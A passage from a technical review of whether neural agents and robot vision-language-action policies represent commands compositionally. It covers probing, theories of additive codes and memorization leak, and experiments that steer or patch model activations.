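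The study measured parallelism rather than cross-condition accuracy. In the brain, average parallelism in the regions with significant results was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules, where 1 would mean identical directions. Ordinary probes could read the rules from these regions and others, so here too a readable rule did not guarantee a consistent direction. In the networks, pretraining on single rules increased parallelism, and pretraining on pairs of rules increased it further.

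### When the probe becomes part of the training

In *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) trained a probe together with the agent. The agent moved through a grid world and followed instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". At every step, the probe, a linear classifier, predicted the current target from the agent's recurrent state. Its errors also changed the agent's weights, which a probe normally leaves unchanged.

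After training, the researchers recorded states from this agent and from an ordinary one and trained a fresh classifier on each set. Accuracy was higher on states from the agent that had trained with a classifier, so the joint training had changed the states. It had not necessarily made them compositional, because the classifier had a separate label for every pairing of color and object type. It could have predicted these labels from states that worked like a lookup table, with one axis for "green ball" and another for "green box".

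To test generalization, the researchers gave one object an unknown color, an unknown type, or both. The table shows the success rates in percent, first for training without the classifier and then for training with it.

| Instructions | Unknown color | Unknown type | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, "before" | 76 → 77 | 22 → 35 | 31 → 41 |
| Two targets, "before" or "after" | 67 → 68 | 12 → 25 | 14 → 40 |
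| Two targets, with repeat visits | 45 → 59 | 17 → 10 | 28 → 11 |
| Three targets | 48 → 54 | 7 → 24 | 13 → 33 |

Success rose in ten of the twelve cases and fell in two, both with repeat visits. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. The test also differs from one with held-out combinations, because the agent had never learned the new words. It could work out the target only by recognizing the other object and ruling it out.

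van der Meer and colleagues then limited the classifier to at most three questions per episode. A fresh classifier found these agents' states harder to read than those of agents questioned at every step. Yet with an unknown object type, they succeeded more often on both kinds of instruction tested (42% against 35%, and 33% against 25%), so the agents with the more readable states were not the ones that generalized better.

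## Whether additive structure predicts success on new combinations

Researchers measure how additive an agent's states are largely because they expect additive states to help with new combinations. The robot-arm study could not settle whether they do, because its groups with more regular arrangements had also trained on more combinations. In theoretical work, Uselis and colleagues assume success on all combinations and derive what the states must look like, while Lippl and Stachenfeld assume states with compositional structure and derive when success follows. In both theories, the states are fixed and only a linear readout is trained, which, like a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state.

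### What stable transfer requires

Uselis and colleagues consider any number of concepts, k, each with two values. The verb and the color in the grid of four commands are two such concepts. One readout per concept learns from some of the combinations, and the theory sets three requirements:

- **Divisibility.** For every combination, the state space contains some point that the readouts would classify as that combination.
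- **Transferability.** After training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it sets a minimum size for the state space. Representing k concepts requires at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

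They prove their result for two rules on permitted training sets. One permits every set with one more combination than half the grid. The other permits every "cross", meaning one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With two verbs and two colors, both rules permit any three of the four commands, so the requirements apply to the probe from the previous section that was trained on three commands and tested on the fourth.

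Under these conditions, the states must be exactly additive, and the change from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from "push" to "lift". The proof uses a known property of gradient descent. When a boundary can separate two classes, training with the standard classification loss turns the boundary toward the one with the widest margin. Scale the readout so that the training states nearest to this boundary score +1 on one side and −1 on the other. For the four commands, the argument then runs as follows:

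1. Leave out "lift blue". "Push blue" is now the only blue command in training, so it must be the nearest blue state and must score exactly +1. Leaving out each of the other commands in turn puts a different command in this position.
2. By stability, all four training sets produce the same color readout. That readout gives +1 to both blue commands and −1 to both red ones. Likewise, the verb readout gives +1 to both "lift" commands and −1 to both "push" commands.
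3. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the classes. With "lift blue" left out, this line runs to "push blue" from a point between "push red" and "lift red". If the point were anywhere except at "push red", the step along the line would lower the verb score.
4. With "lift red" left out, the shortest line runs from "push red" to a point between "push blue" and "lift blue". If the point were anywhere except at "push blue", the step would raise the verb score.
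5. By stability, the steps in 3 and 4 are the same vector, which cannot both lower and raise the verb score. Both must therefore run from "push red" to "push blue". The same reasoning under "lift" gives the same step from "lift red" to "lift blue", so the interaction is zero.
6. This step leaves the verb score unchanged. The weights of the verb readout point along the step from "push" to "lift", so the two steps are at right angles.

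Conversely, if two-valued concepts have additive, orthogonal states, any permitted training set yields the same correct readouts. When concepts have more values and the directions are not orthogonal, someone who knows the word vectors can still construct correct readouts, but ordinary training may not produce them.

This proof depends mainly on stability. Suppose that "push red" is at (0, 0), "push blue" at (0, 4), "lift red" at (4, 0) and "lift blue" at (5, 5). The interaction is (1, 1), so the code is not additive. Yet widest-margin readouts trained on any three of these commands classify both words of the fourth correctly. The boundary changes depending on which command is missing. For color, it is horizontal when either "lift" command is missing, and it tilts in one direction or the other when a "push" command is missing. The code meets the first two requirements but fails the third,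 stability.

The theorem therefore shows that additive structure is necessary for identical predictions after every retraining, but correct answers on new combinations do not require it. Uselis and colleagues call this stability an idealization and leave approximate versions for later work. They also construct states that linear readouts classify perfectly even though the additive R² is as low as 0.32.

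### Additive scores and accuracy in image encoders

To see how close existing networks come to this ideal, Uselis and colleagues examined pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned images, while DINO learns from images alone. The three main datasets systematically varied four to seven concepts, such as shape, color, size and position. For each concept, the team trained a linear probe on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. After whitening, they measured the additive R² only in the directions that the probes used. The table compares the results with those of an untrained encoder.

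| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Additive R² | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Similarity of directions for different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The two ranges for R² overlap because the datasets differ, but on each dataset every pretrained model scored above the baseline. A sum of concept vectors still left about half the variance unexplained. This unexplained variance was spread over many directions, with none dominant, which is evidence against a single strong interaction like the one in the swapped code. It could still come from a conjunctive part that gives each combination its own direction, which would also spread the variance out.

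The second row gives the average absolute cosine between directions for different concepts. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The pretrained encoders are somewhat above this, so the informative comparison is with the untrained encoder, whose concept directions overlap far more.

Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. The trend held for probes trained on 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, but flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. The untrained encoder had both the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy.

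Part of this correlation may come from the method. The same probes supply the accuracy and select the directions for the R², so a poor probe can lower both numbers. Consistent with this, the R² rises in one of the paper's checks when the probes get more training data, although the encoder's states stay the same. Uselis and colleagues also repeated the analysis on two datasets with directions taken from the models' text encoders, which required no probe training, and found the same trend. That makes noisy probes a less likely explanation, but both numbers still depended on the same directions. An encoder that is better in general could also score higher on both without one causing the other.

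The theorem applies less directly to agents than to image encoders. It assumes that the states for all combinations are fixed, including those the readout has not seen, and that only the readout is retrained on different sets of combinations. An agent usually learns its states and its movements together, from a single set of commands. Its state for a held-out command might land anywhere, like the vector for the missing "queen", and no readout could then correct for that. The layers that turn an agent's state into movement are also often nonlinear. The theorem covers such layers only if all but the last are treated as part of the encoder, and the claim about additivity then applies to the input to the last layer instead of the agent's original state.

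### Values for parts that occurred in training

Lippl and Stachenfeld begin with states that are compositionally structured in their broad sense of the term, which includes even the one-hot code. They then train a linear readout by gradient descent, starting from zero weights, to produce a target number for each training command.

The output of such a readout is a weighted sum of the similarities between the current command and each training command. Write a for the weight of a training command, and s₀, s₁ and s₂ for the similarity of commands that share no, one or two words. When "lift blue" is held out, no training command shares both of its words, so

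output = s₀ × (sum of a over all commands) + (s₁ − s₀) × (sum of a over "lift" commands + sum of a over blue commands)

For a held-out command, the readout's output is a constant plus a value for "lift" plus a value for "blue". For a command that occurred in training, the output has one more term, (s₂ − 2s₁ + s₀) times that command's own weight. The factor in parentheses is zero in an additive code and positive in codes with a conjunctive part. When it is positive, the extra term lets the readout memorize any training targets, but it contributes nothing on a held-out command.

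Lippl and Stachenfeld call this pattern conjunction-wise additivity. With longer commands, the output on a new combination is the sum of a value for each word and a value for each smaller group of words that occurred together in training.

The result limits which tasks such a readout can extend to new combinations. Suppose the target force is a factor for the verb (1 for "push", 3 for "lift") times the weight of the block (1 for red, 2 for blue). The targets for the three trained commands are 1, 2 and 3, and the correct force for "lift blue" is 6. With an additive code, the readout gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A code with a conjunctive part doesn't help, because the readout still adds a value for each word.

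A similar contrast appears in reasoning about relations. After learning that A ranks above B and B above C, a readout can infer that A ranks above C by giving each item a rank and subtracting. But after learning that A belongs with B and B with C, it cannot infer that A belongs with C, because no sum of one value per item expresses whether two items match.

### Memorization leak

The readout may learn the wrong sum even on tasks that a sum can solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with addition. Each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. In the sparsest version, training covers only the 17 pairs in which at least one symbol has the value 0. These pairs form a cross, the same design that Uselis and colleagues use.

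The outcome depends on the salience of single symbols in the code, S = (s₁ − s₀) / (s₂ − s₀). It is 0.5 in an additive code and 0 in a lookup table. The remaining salience, 1 − 2S, belongs to the conjunction. Take S = 0.4, so that each of the two symbols has a salience of 0.4 and the conjunction has 0.2, and consider the training pair (3, 0):

1. The readout must produce 3. The second symbol, 0, occurs with positive and negative targets that cancel out, so it contributes nothing.
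2. The work falls to the first symbol and the conjunction. Many divisions would fit the data, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights. This division is proportional to salience, 0.4 to 0.2, so the symbol supplies 2 and the conjunction supplies 1.
3. For the held-out pair (3, 4), the conjunction is new and supplies nothing. The symbols supply 2 and 2.67, and the output is 4.67 where the correct answer is 7.

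Every output on a held-out pair shrinks by the same factor. If training covers all pairs that contain at least one of p chosen values, and both the chosen values and the full range average to zero, the factor is

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With p = 1 and S = 0.4, this gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The table lists other cases, including the random networks from the baselines section.

| Code | S | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
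|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One random layer | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Example above | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Three random layers | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this distortion memorization leak. It can be large even when the additive score is high. In a grid of two verbs and two colors, a code with S = 0.4 has an additive R² of 0.91, yet with the sparsest training the output falls a third short of the correct value. More training combinations reduce this shortfall. The formula is the same whether the held-out values lie inside or outside the range of the chosen ones.

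The practical effect depends on what the agent outputs. If it only chooses between left and right, shrinking the score leaves the choice unchanged. If the output is a distance or a joint angle, the agent could make the right kind of movement but stop short. An experimenter who counts only successes and failures would then see either no effect or a complete failure, depending on how much error the task allows.

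### Shortcut bias

In another of their tasks, one part of the input determines which other part matters. Suppose a robot is given commands to sort objects into a left and a right bin, and the first word of each command determines whether it sorts by color or by shape. Three of the six colors belong on the left and three on the right, and the six shapes are split the same way. In the hardest version, training leaves out every object whose color belongs on the right and whose shape belongs on the left.

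A sum can solve this task because the readout needs only one value for each color under "by color" and one for each shape under "by shape", and all of these pairs occur in training. However, two thirds of the training objects go left under "by color" and two thirds go right under "by shape". A readout that uses only the instruction is therefore right two thirds of the time, and it can memorize the exceptions. This shortcut is always wrong on the held-out objects.

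Lippl and Stachenfeld found that each model succeeded on either all or none of the held-out cases. In the hardest version, models needed a code in which pairs were prominent compared with single words to succeed. The models that failed put much larger weights on the instruction alone and on the full combination. When training left out fewer objects, so the shortcut was right in only 9/16 of the training cases, a much wider range of codes succeeded.

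A more additive code is not always better. In this task, the effect of a color depends on the instruction, so a readout from a purely additive code could not learn even the training examples. The conjunctive part of the code makes this task solvable, although it causes memorization leak in the addition task.

### Networks that also learn their states

Both failures follow from a theory of fixed states, so Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether the failures also occur in networks that learn all their layers. They built inputs from pairs or triples of small images, using handwritten digits for convolutional networks and photographs of objects for residual networks and vision transformers.

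On the addition task, outputs for new combinations were again smaller than the correct values and roughly proportional to them. Training on more combinations reduced the shrinkage, as the formula predicts. Moving the images further apart, which made the convolutional networks' states less conjunctive, also reduced it. On the sorting task, all three types of network did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest one, which indicates a shortcut.

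The results agree with the theory only qualitatively. The salience changed during training, so the assumption of fixed states did not hold, and the shrinkage did not follow the formula exactly. In one comparison, with four chosen values, the results depended on whether the new values lay outside the range of the old ones, although the theory predicts that this makes no difference. Simple fully connected networks showed no shrinkage on pairs inside the training range. The researchers also examined 1,800 existing models designed to separate factors such as position and shape. In these models, higher salience of single factors was not associated with smaller errors, perhaps because similar positions had similar states, which violates the definition of compositional structure.

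Learning the states can also remove the limit on which tasks a network can solve. When Lippl and Stachenfeld gave a small network tiny starting weights, which makes its states change more during training, it learned to infer that A belongs with C. Its units had learned to treat matching items identically. Networks with large starting weights, whose states barely changed, failed. A convolutional network also failed when the two digits lay on top of each other, but it improved as they moved farther apart. For an agent trained end to end, conjunction-wise additivity is therefore a testable tendency rather than a strict limit.

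### Where the two theories meet

Both theories cover a color readout that trains on three of the four commands. For a readout without an adjustable threshold, Lippl and Stachenfeld derive how strongly it classifies the fourth command, on a scale where the training commands score 1. If identical commands have a similarity of 1 and commands with no word in common have 0, the score is

2S² / (1 − 2S²)

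In an additive code, S is 0.5 and the score is 1, as stability requires. At S = 0.4 the score drops to 0.47, and in a lookup table the score is 0. A modest conjunctive part therefore breaks stability long before it causes a wrong answer. This fits the encoders in the survey, which were far from exactly additive but still recognized many unseen combinations.

The theories differ in what they assume about training. Uselis and colleagues require success after training on any permitted set of combinations. This assumption excludes shortcuts, because a readout that depended on the peculiarities of one set would change with the next. Lippl and Stachenfeld examine particular training sets, including biased ones, where the same states can lead to success or failure depending on which combinations are missing.

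The tasks also differ. Uselis and colleagues' readouts only identify the words, and a sum of word values is enough for that. An agent has to turn the words into a movement, which may depend on how they combine with each other and with the scene. A high additive score is therefore good evidence that a later layer can find "blue" in a new command, but weaker evidence that the agent will act on it correctly.

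### A description that fits only familiar inputs

An additive fit is a simplified description of the agent, and it may match the agent well on trained combinations but badly on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets. They simplified the trained networks by projecting internal vectors onto a few directions or replacing them with cluster centers, then compared the simplified networks' outputs with those of the originals.

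The simplified networks closely matched the originals on inputs like those in training but diverged from them on inputs with new structures. In some cases the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, while in others the simplified version did better. Someone who studied only the simplified networks could therefore have underestimated or overestimated how well the originals handle new structures.

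For an agent with a grid of commands, the internal states on held-out combinations need to be tested separately, and so does the behavior that follows from them. A plot, a set of clusters or an additive fit based on trained combinations does not describe what happens on held-out ones.

### Measuring representation and success in agents

*Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) studies the link by shaping a robot policy's representations during training. An additional training objective pulls the representation of the current situation toward those of the situations that follow it. The aim is for a policy that has learned single steps to carry out a compound task made of several. Policies trained with this objective did better on compound tasks, both in simulation and on real robots.

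This is closer to a causal test than a correlation between models is, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect on behavior. But the objective changes the policy in several ways at once, and we cannot tell from the success rate which change helped. The tasks also combine steps performed in sequence, whereas a command such as "lift blue" combines words that apply together. The result supports shaping representations as a method, but it does not establish that additive states for verbs and colors caused the success.

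*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) shows how to keep the two measurements separate in much simpler agents. It trains recurrent networks to steer hidden automata, machines that have a few states and update their state with every symbol. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the symbols on the other steps are random. It sees the symbols but never the state, and it is rewarded only at the end, if the count of 1s is even.

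Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible result. In the parity task, a perfect agent succeeds whenever it controls the last step and half the time otherwise, for an overall success rate of 75%. Random play succeeds in 50% of episodes, or 0.67 of the maximum. Allchin separately used a linear probe to measure how well the true state could be read from the network's activity, compared with always guessing the most frequent state. Allchin also trained the same type of network to report the state directly, which it did perfectly, so any later shortfall was a failure of learning rather than capacity.

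The table gives the reward, as a share of the maximum, and the probe's gain in accuracy over guessing. In the second task, the agent has to track the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by three. A2C and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO is the stronger one. Both rows use the version that gives every step equal credit for the final reward.

| Agent | Parity, reward | Parity, probe gain | Remainder, reward | Remainder, probe gain |
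|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Reward and state learning rose together here. They also rose together when A2C trained five times longer on the remainder task, with reward reaching 0.95 and state learning 0.34. The longer training changed neither on parity. Across a larger set of new automata, the failures followed a pattern that can be identified before training. In some automata, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses track of the state can never recover. Of 103 automata of this kind, 86 produced agents whose activity did not reveal the state well enough to pass. Most of these agents also earned little reward. Agents rarely earned high reward without their activity revealing the state.

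In one comparison, agents with a more readable state generalized better to longer episodes. The task involved remainders after division by five, and the agents saw an extra symbol that revealed the state on at least one step in ten. Some agents also had to predict this symbol. On episodes of familiar length, this barely changed the reward (0.93 against 0.90) but raised the probe gain from 0.38 to 0.47. On much longer episodes, the reward was 0.80 with the prediction and 0.61 without it. With only five training runs per group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the prediction task could have helped in ways other than making the state more readable.

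Allchin's automata have no verbs or colors, and the probe does not test whether states combine additively. But the design would also work for commands. For held-out commands, an experimenter could report success as a share of the best achievable, an additive score, and whether the network can represent the commands at all. These results would show which agents succeed despite a low additive score and which fail despite a high one.

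## Changing a state and watching the behavior

The tests so far only observe the agent's states, so they can't show whether the layers that produce movement depend on the structure found in those states. When a policy fails to follow a prompt that can be decoded from its states with a classifier, Grant and colleagues attribute the failure to the pathway that produces the actions. To test whether the movement depends on the structure, the experimenter has to change the state itself while keeping the command and the scene the same.

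### Reading a feature and controlling it

The usual standard requires that a simple classifier read the word reliably from the state and that a deliberate change to the state alter the behavior as predicted. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call these properties observability and controllability, neither of which implies the other. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function recovers its value for every input. It is controllable if a single rule for changing the state produces the desired behavior for every input.

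*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe is accurate on new recordings similar to its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, remains accurate after the experimenter changes the input on which the feature depends. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the height of the object named in the command, but the red mug is the only target in its training data. The probe may predict the height of the red mug whichever object is named, and changing the command to name the blue bowl would expose this.

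The causal criterion, steerability, compares editing the agent's state with changing its input. For a grid of commands, if the experimenter edits a state from red to blue, the agent should act as it would if the command had contained "blue".

### Adding "blue" to "lift red"

The basic experiment carries the effect of a color from one verb to another:

1. Record the states for "push red" and "push blue" in the same scene, and subtract the first from the second.
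2. Give the agent the command "lift red", and add this difference to its state at the same layer and moment.
3. Let the agent act, and note which block it handles and what it does with it.

The sum is the same as in the leave-one-out prediction for "lift blue", but now the agent acts from the resulting state.

| Code | Shift from red to blue under "push" | "Lift red" after the shift | Nearest normal state |
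|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | lift blue |
| Swapped | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | lift red |
| One-hot | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, 0) | lift red and push blue (tie) |

The shift reaches "lift blue" only in the additive code, so an agent with this code should lift the blue block. In the swapped code, the shift moves the state away from "lift blue", and the agent will probably keep lifting the red block. In the one-hot code, the new state mixes the activity for "lift red" and "push blue". We cannot predict from distances what an agent will do in such a state, because that depends on its later layers.

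### Swapping, removing and controlling

The experimenter can also copy part of a state from one run into another, instead of adding a direction. Researchers call this activation patching. In the additive code, copying the second number from "push blue" into "lift red" gives (4, 1), the state for "lift blue". In the swapped code, the second number is already 1 in both states, so the copy changes nothing.

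A third method removes a factor by replacing its part of the state with an average. Setting the second number of "lift red" to 0.5 gives (4, 0.5) in both the additive and the swapped code, halfway between the two "lift" commands. The agent should then still lift something, but no longer select it by color. Removal can show that the agent needs the second number to tell the colors apart, but not that "blue" has the same effect under both verbs. To test that, the experimenter has to take a change found with one verb and apply it to the other.

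Any large enough change may disturb the agent, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. This is a weak control, because a random vector will usually be nearly at right angles to the directions that affect behavior. A stricter control is to add the real shift for another word. If adding the shift from red to green also makes the agent choose the blue block, the shifts are not specific to their colors.

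The experimenter also has to score the verb, because a change meant for the color can alter the verb as well. The tilted additive code shows how this happens. A probe with weights w = (−1, 2) reads its color exactly, giving 0 for red and 3 for blue. Buurmeijer and colleagues use the smallest shift that brings a probe's output to a target value:

shift = (target − current output) × w / |w|²

For "lift red", this is 3 × (−1, 2) / 5 = (−0.6, 1.2), which moves the state from (2, 1) to (1.4, 2.2). The probe's output is now 3, the value for blue. But the new state is only 0.45 from "push blue" and 1.79 from "lift blue", so the agent may push the block instead of lifting it. Adding the difference between the recorded "push" states, (1, 2), to "lift red" gives exactly "lift blue", (3, 3), so a direction that is good for reading a word can be poor for changing it.

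The edited state may lie outside the range the agent normally visits. For example, the swapped code never produces the value 2 in its second number, and the one-hot code never produces −1. Behavior from such states is weak evidence about how the agent normally works. The experimenter can compare the edited state's distance from the nearest recorded state with the usual spread between recordings, and try smaller shifts. An effect that appears only when the shift is several times as long as the natural step from red to blue may come from disturbing the agent's normal processing.

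### Changing how the arm moves

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) intervened on two robot policies, as reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. The researchers compared each vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it promoted. They then grouped neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow" or "up", and held a group's activity at a chosen value while the policy ran.

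The simulation tests of OpenVLA covered ten tasks with ten episodes each. Activating the "fast" neurons moved the arm 27.73% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison went slightly in the opposite direction. Activating "up" neurons produced an average displacement of 0.098 when done in all layers, 0.086 in the late layers, and only 0.007 in the early layers.

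Häon and colleagues then fine-tuned π0-FAST on a physical arm, using demonstrations that varied in height or speed and prompts that didn't mention the variation. Over ten episodes per condition, intervening on the "low" neurons produced the lowest trajectories, and intervening on the "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Intervening on the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast. Random neurons also had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the prompt worked less well than the intervention. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered policy's actions, so the "slow" result applies only to predicted movements.

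The researchers take their results as causal evidence of compositional semantics. The random control supports a causal link between these neurons and the manner of movement, but a compositional claim would also require that "slow" changes only the speed, whatever the verb and object, including in combinations the policy has not learned.

The target of a movement may be harder to change than its manner. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steered the OpenVLA-OFT policy toward or away from a particular mug. The path and speed changed, but the policy still went to the white mug, its first subgoal. Measuring only the distance to the intended mug could make this look like a success, although the choice of object did not change.

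### Blending two learned tasks

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, used interventions to produce new combinations. The policy π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. For each learned task, Li averaged the states over 20 demonstrations at each word position and layer, and called the result the task's text latent.

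To check that the latents controlled behavior, Li replaced the instruction with blanks and added the latent back. The success rate on three sets of ten tasks rose from 28%, 16% and 23% to 94%, 82% and 81%. With the original instructions, the success rate was 95% to 98%.

For a new combination, Li blended the latents of two learned tasks, T₁ and T₂. At time step i, the method adds

(1 − 2i/λ) × (T₁ − T₂)

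to the states, where λ is roughly the length of an episode. The addition favors the first task at the start, vanishes halfway through and favors the second task at the end. On 20 new combinations, success rose from 9% to 83%.

Much of this gain is possible without changing the states. When Li replaced the first task's instruction with the second's halfway through, the success rate was 69%. Blending with a blank prompt gave only 25%, so the words of the new instruction also contributed. In each case the experimenter chooses the two tasks and when to switch between them. The experiment therefore shows that π0 can join two learned movements in a new sequence, but not that its state for the new instruction contains a part for the cream cheese and a part for the cabinet. To test for an additive code, an experimenter would add one fixed shift for the destination and keep it throughout the episode.

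The parts that Li recombined also do not seem to stand for objects. In four of the new tasks, an unfamiliar object occupied a place that π0 had learned to reach. Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood during training, moved the bottle elsewhere in the scene, and used the latent and the words for the wine bottle. The arm went to the bottle's old position and picked up the orange juice. π0 averaged 85% success on these four tasks. Li calls this spatial overfitting, because "wine bottle" has come to mean whatever is in the bottle's old position. When Li moved the targets to new positions in another set of tasks, π0 and three other policies failed every time.

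### Where a changed instruction takes effect

Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find the layers where an instruction influences the predicted movement. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded episodes and changed the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, objects absent from the scene, and no text. They copied activity from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured how the error in the predicted action changed.

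This exact method needs another run for every layer, so for the full survey the researchers used a faster approximation called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (original activity − altered activity) · gradient of the error

The gradient describes how the error responds to very small changes, so the estimate can be wrong for large ones. Suppose the agent chooses the blue block whenever the second number exceeds 0.5. At "lift red", this number is 0 and a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Attribution patching would therefore estimate no effect, although raising the number to 1 makes the agent choose the blue block.

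The estimates agreed closely with exact patching in GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in four of π0.5's layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave values between −0.05 and −0.35. The map of GR00T N1.7 is therefore more reliable, and it shows the strongest response to reversed directions in layers 3, 5 and 7. The estimates for π0.5 point to its first few layers, layer 6 and the layers after 12, but exact patching of selected layers confirms mainly the early ones.

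The policy π0.5 responded somewhat more to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. But naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect on GR00T N1.7 as using a synonym for the right object, so a response to a noun is not evidence that the policy connects the noun with the object it names.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly turns right, its error rises, just as it would if the policy were confused. The study therefore shows where language affects the predicted action, but not whether the effect is appropriate. No robot carried out the predictions. In some late layers, the effect had the opposite sign. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that later parts of the network may compensate for changes in earlier ones, as others have observed in language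 models.

### Task progress: readable but not steerable

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their three criteria to task progress, defined as the share of an episode remaining, in π0.5. The policy had learned ten tasks from 500 episodes each. At layer 0 of its language model, a linear probe predicted progress with an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers changed the target in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's output barely changed. The probe had probably relied on the images alone, so progress was only weakly decodable with it.

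The researchers then trained a probe at layer 10 on altered instructions as well, which they labelled as no progress because the arm was still moving toward the original object. This probe did respond to the changed noun, although its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. In a separate test on the fruit task, the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes with a changed instruction. The activity at layer 10 thus reflected a change of instruction that the policy did not act on.

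To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the layer-0 state so that the probe would indicate 20% more progress. The readings of probes at the 17 later layers did not change, and the predicted actions stayed far from the actions 20% further into the demonstration. They conclude that progress is readable but not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift.

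Two features of the design further limit this conclusion. First, the direction came from the layer-0 probe, which had failed the stricter reading test, rather than the layer-10 probe, which had passed it. Second, the right action at a later moment depends on where the arm and the objects are by then. The shift did not change the images or the position of the arm, so even a policy that used progress might not have produced the later action.

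Probe directions can work in π0.5 for other features of its behavior. Buurmeijer and colleagues used shifts of the same form to keep such features within chosen limits. In simulation and on a physical arm, the policy stayed within the limits better and still performed its tasks.

### Training a representation to be exchangeable

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, trained policies with interchangeable parts. They first tested existing policies on five new combinations of familiar objects and destinations. Success rates were 2.0% for GR00T N1.7, 2.9% for π0, 19.5% for π0-FAST and 50.9% for π0.5, compared with 89% to 97% on learned combinations. No policy had exceeded 21% without help in Li's tests a year earlier, so the newer π0.5 had reduced the gap between new and learned combinations, though a large one remained.

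Their own benchmark pairs four cube colors with four plate colors, but the demonstrations show only the four combinations in which the colors match. An additive code for all sixteen combinations has seven free vectors, so four combinations cannot determine it. The demonstrations also don't show whether the cube word or the plate word determines which cube to pick up. Failure after ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that a policy cannot compose.

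The researchers' method, CRAFT, supplies the missing information. It gives the policy a skill representation, computed from the images and the instruction, and a state representation, computed from the images alone. One training objective rewards skill representations that still predict the right action when swapped between two executions of the same skill, such as picking up the red cube. Another changes the instruction to a combination that was never demonstrated and trains the resulting skill representation to predict the action in a demonstration of the skill the new instruction requires.

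The table gives success on undemonstrated combinations in percent. The three-step tasks add pressing a button and use two colors.

| Policy | Two steps, ordinary training | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, ordinary training | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with CRAFT and 9 of 60 with ordinary training. The simulated results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each policy using the same trials they report, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences. More important for a compositional claim, CRAFT's training includes instructions for combinations that were never demonstrated, so these combinations are not strictly held out.

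When training included the exchange objective, the skill representations of frames from the demonstrations formed clearer groups by cube or plate color on t-SNE plots. But adding this objective without the changed instructions left success on undemonstrated combinations at 0.3% for π0.5 and 6.1% for GR00T N1.7, so the objective alone is evidently not enough for new combinations.

In π0.5, Yang and colleagues replaced the skill representation in 120 frames with one from another execution and kept everything else fixed. When the replacement came from the same skill, the predicted action changed by only 4.0% on average. Replacements from a different skill changed it much more. The action module therefore uses these representations, and those from different executions of one skill are nearly interchangeable. Training had rewarded this interchangeability, so the test does not show that ordinary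 policies have it. The test also measured only how much the action changed, not whether the arm would now go to the cube targeted in the other execution.

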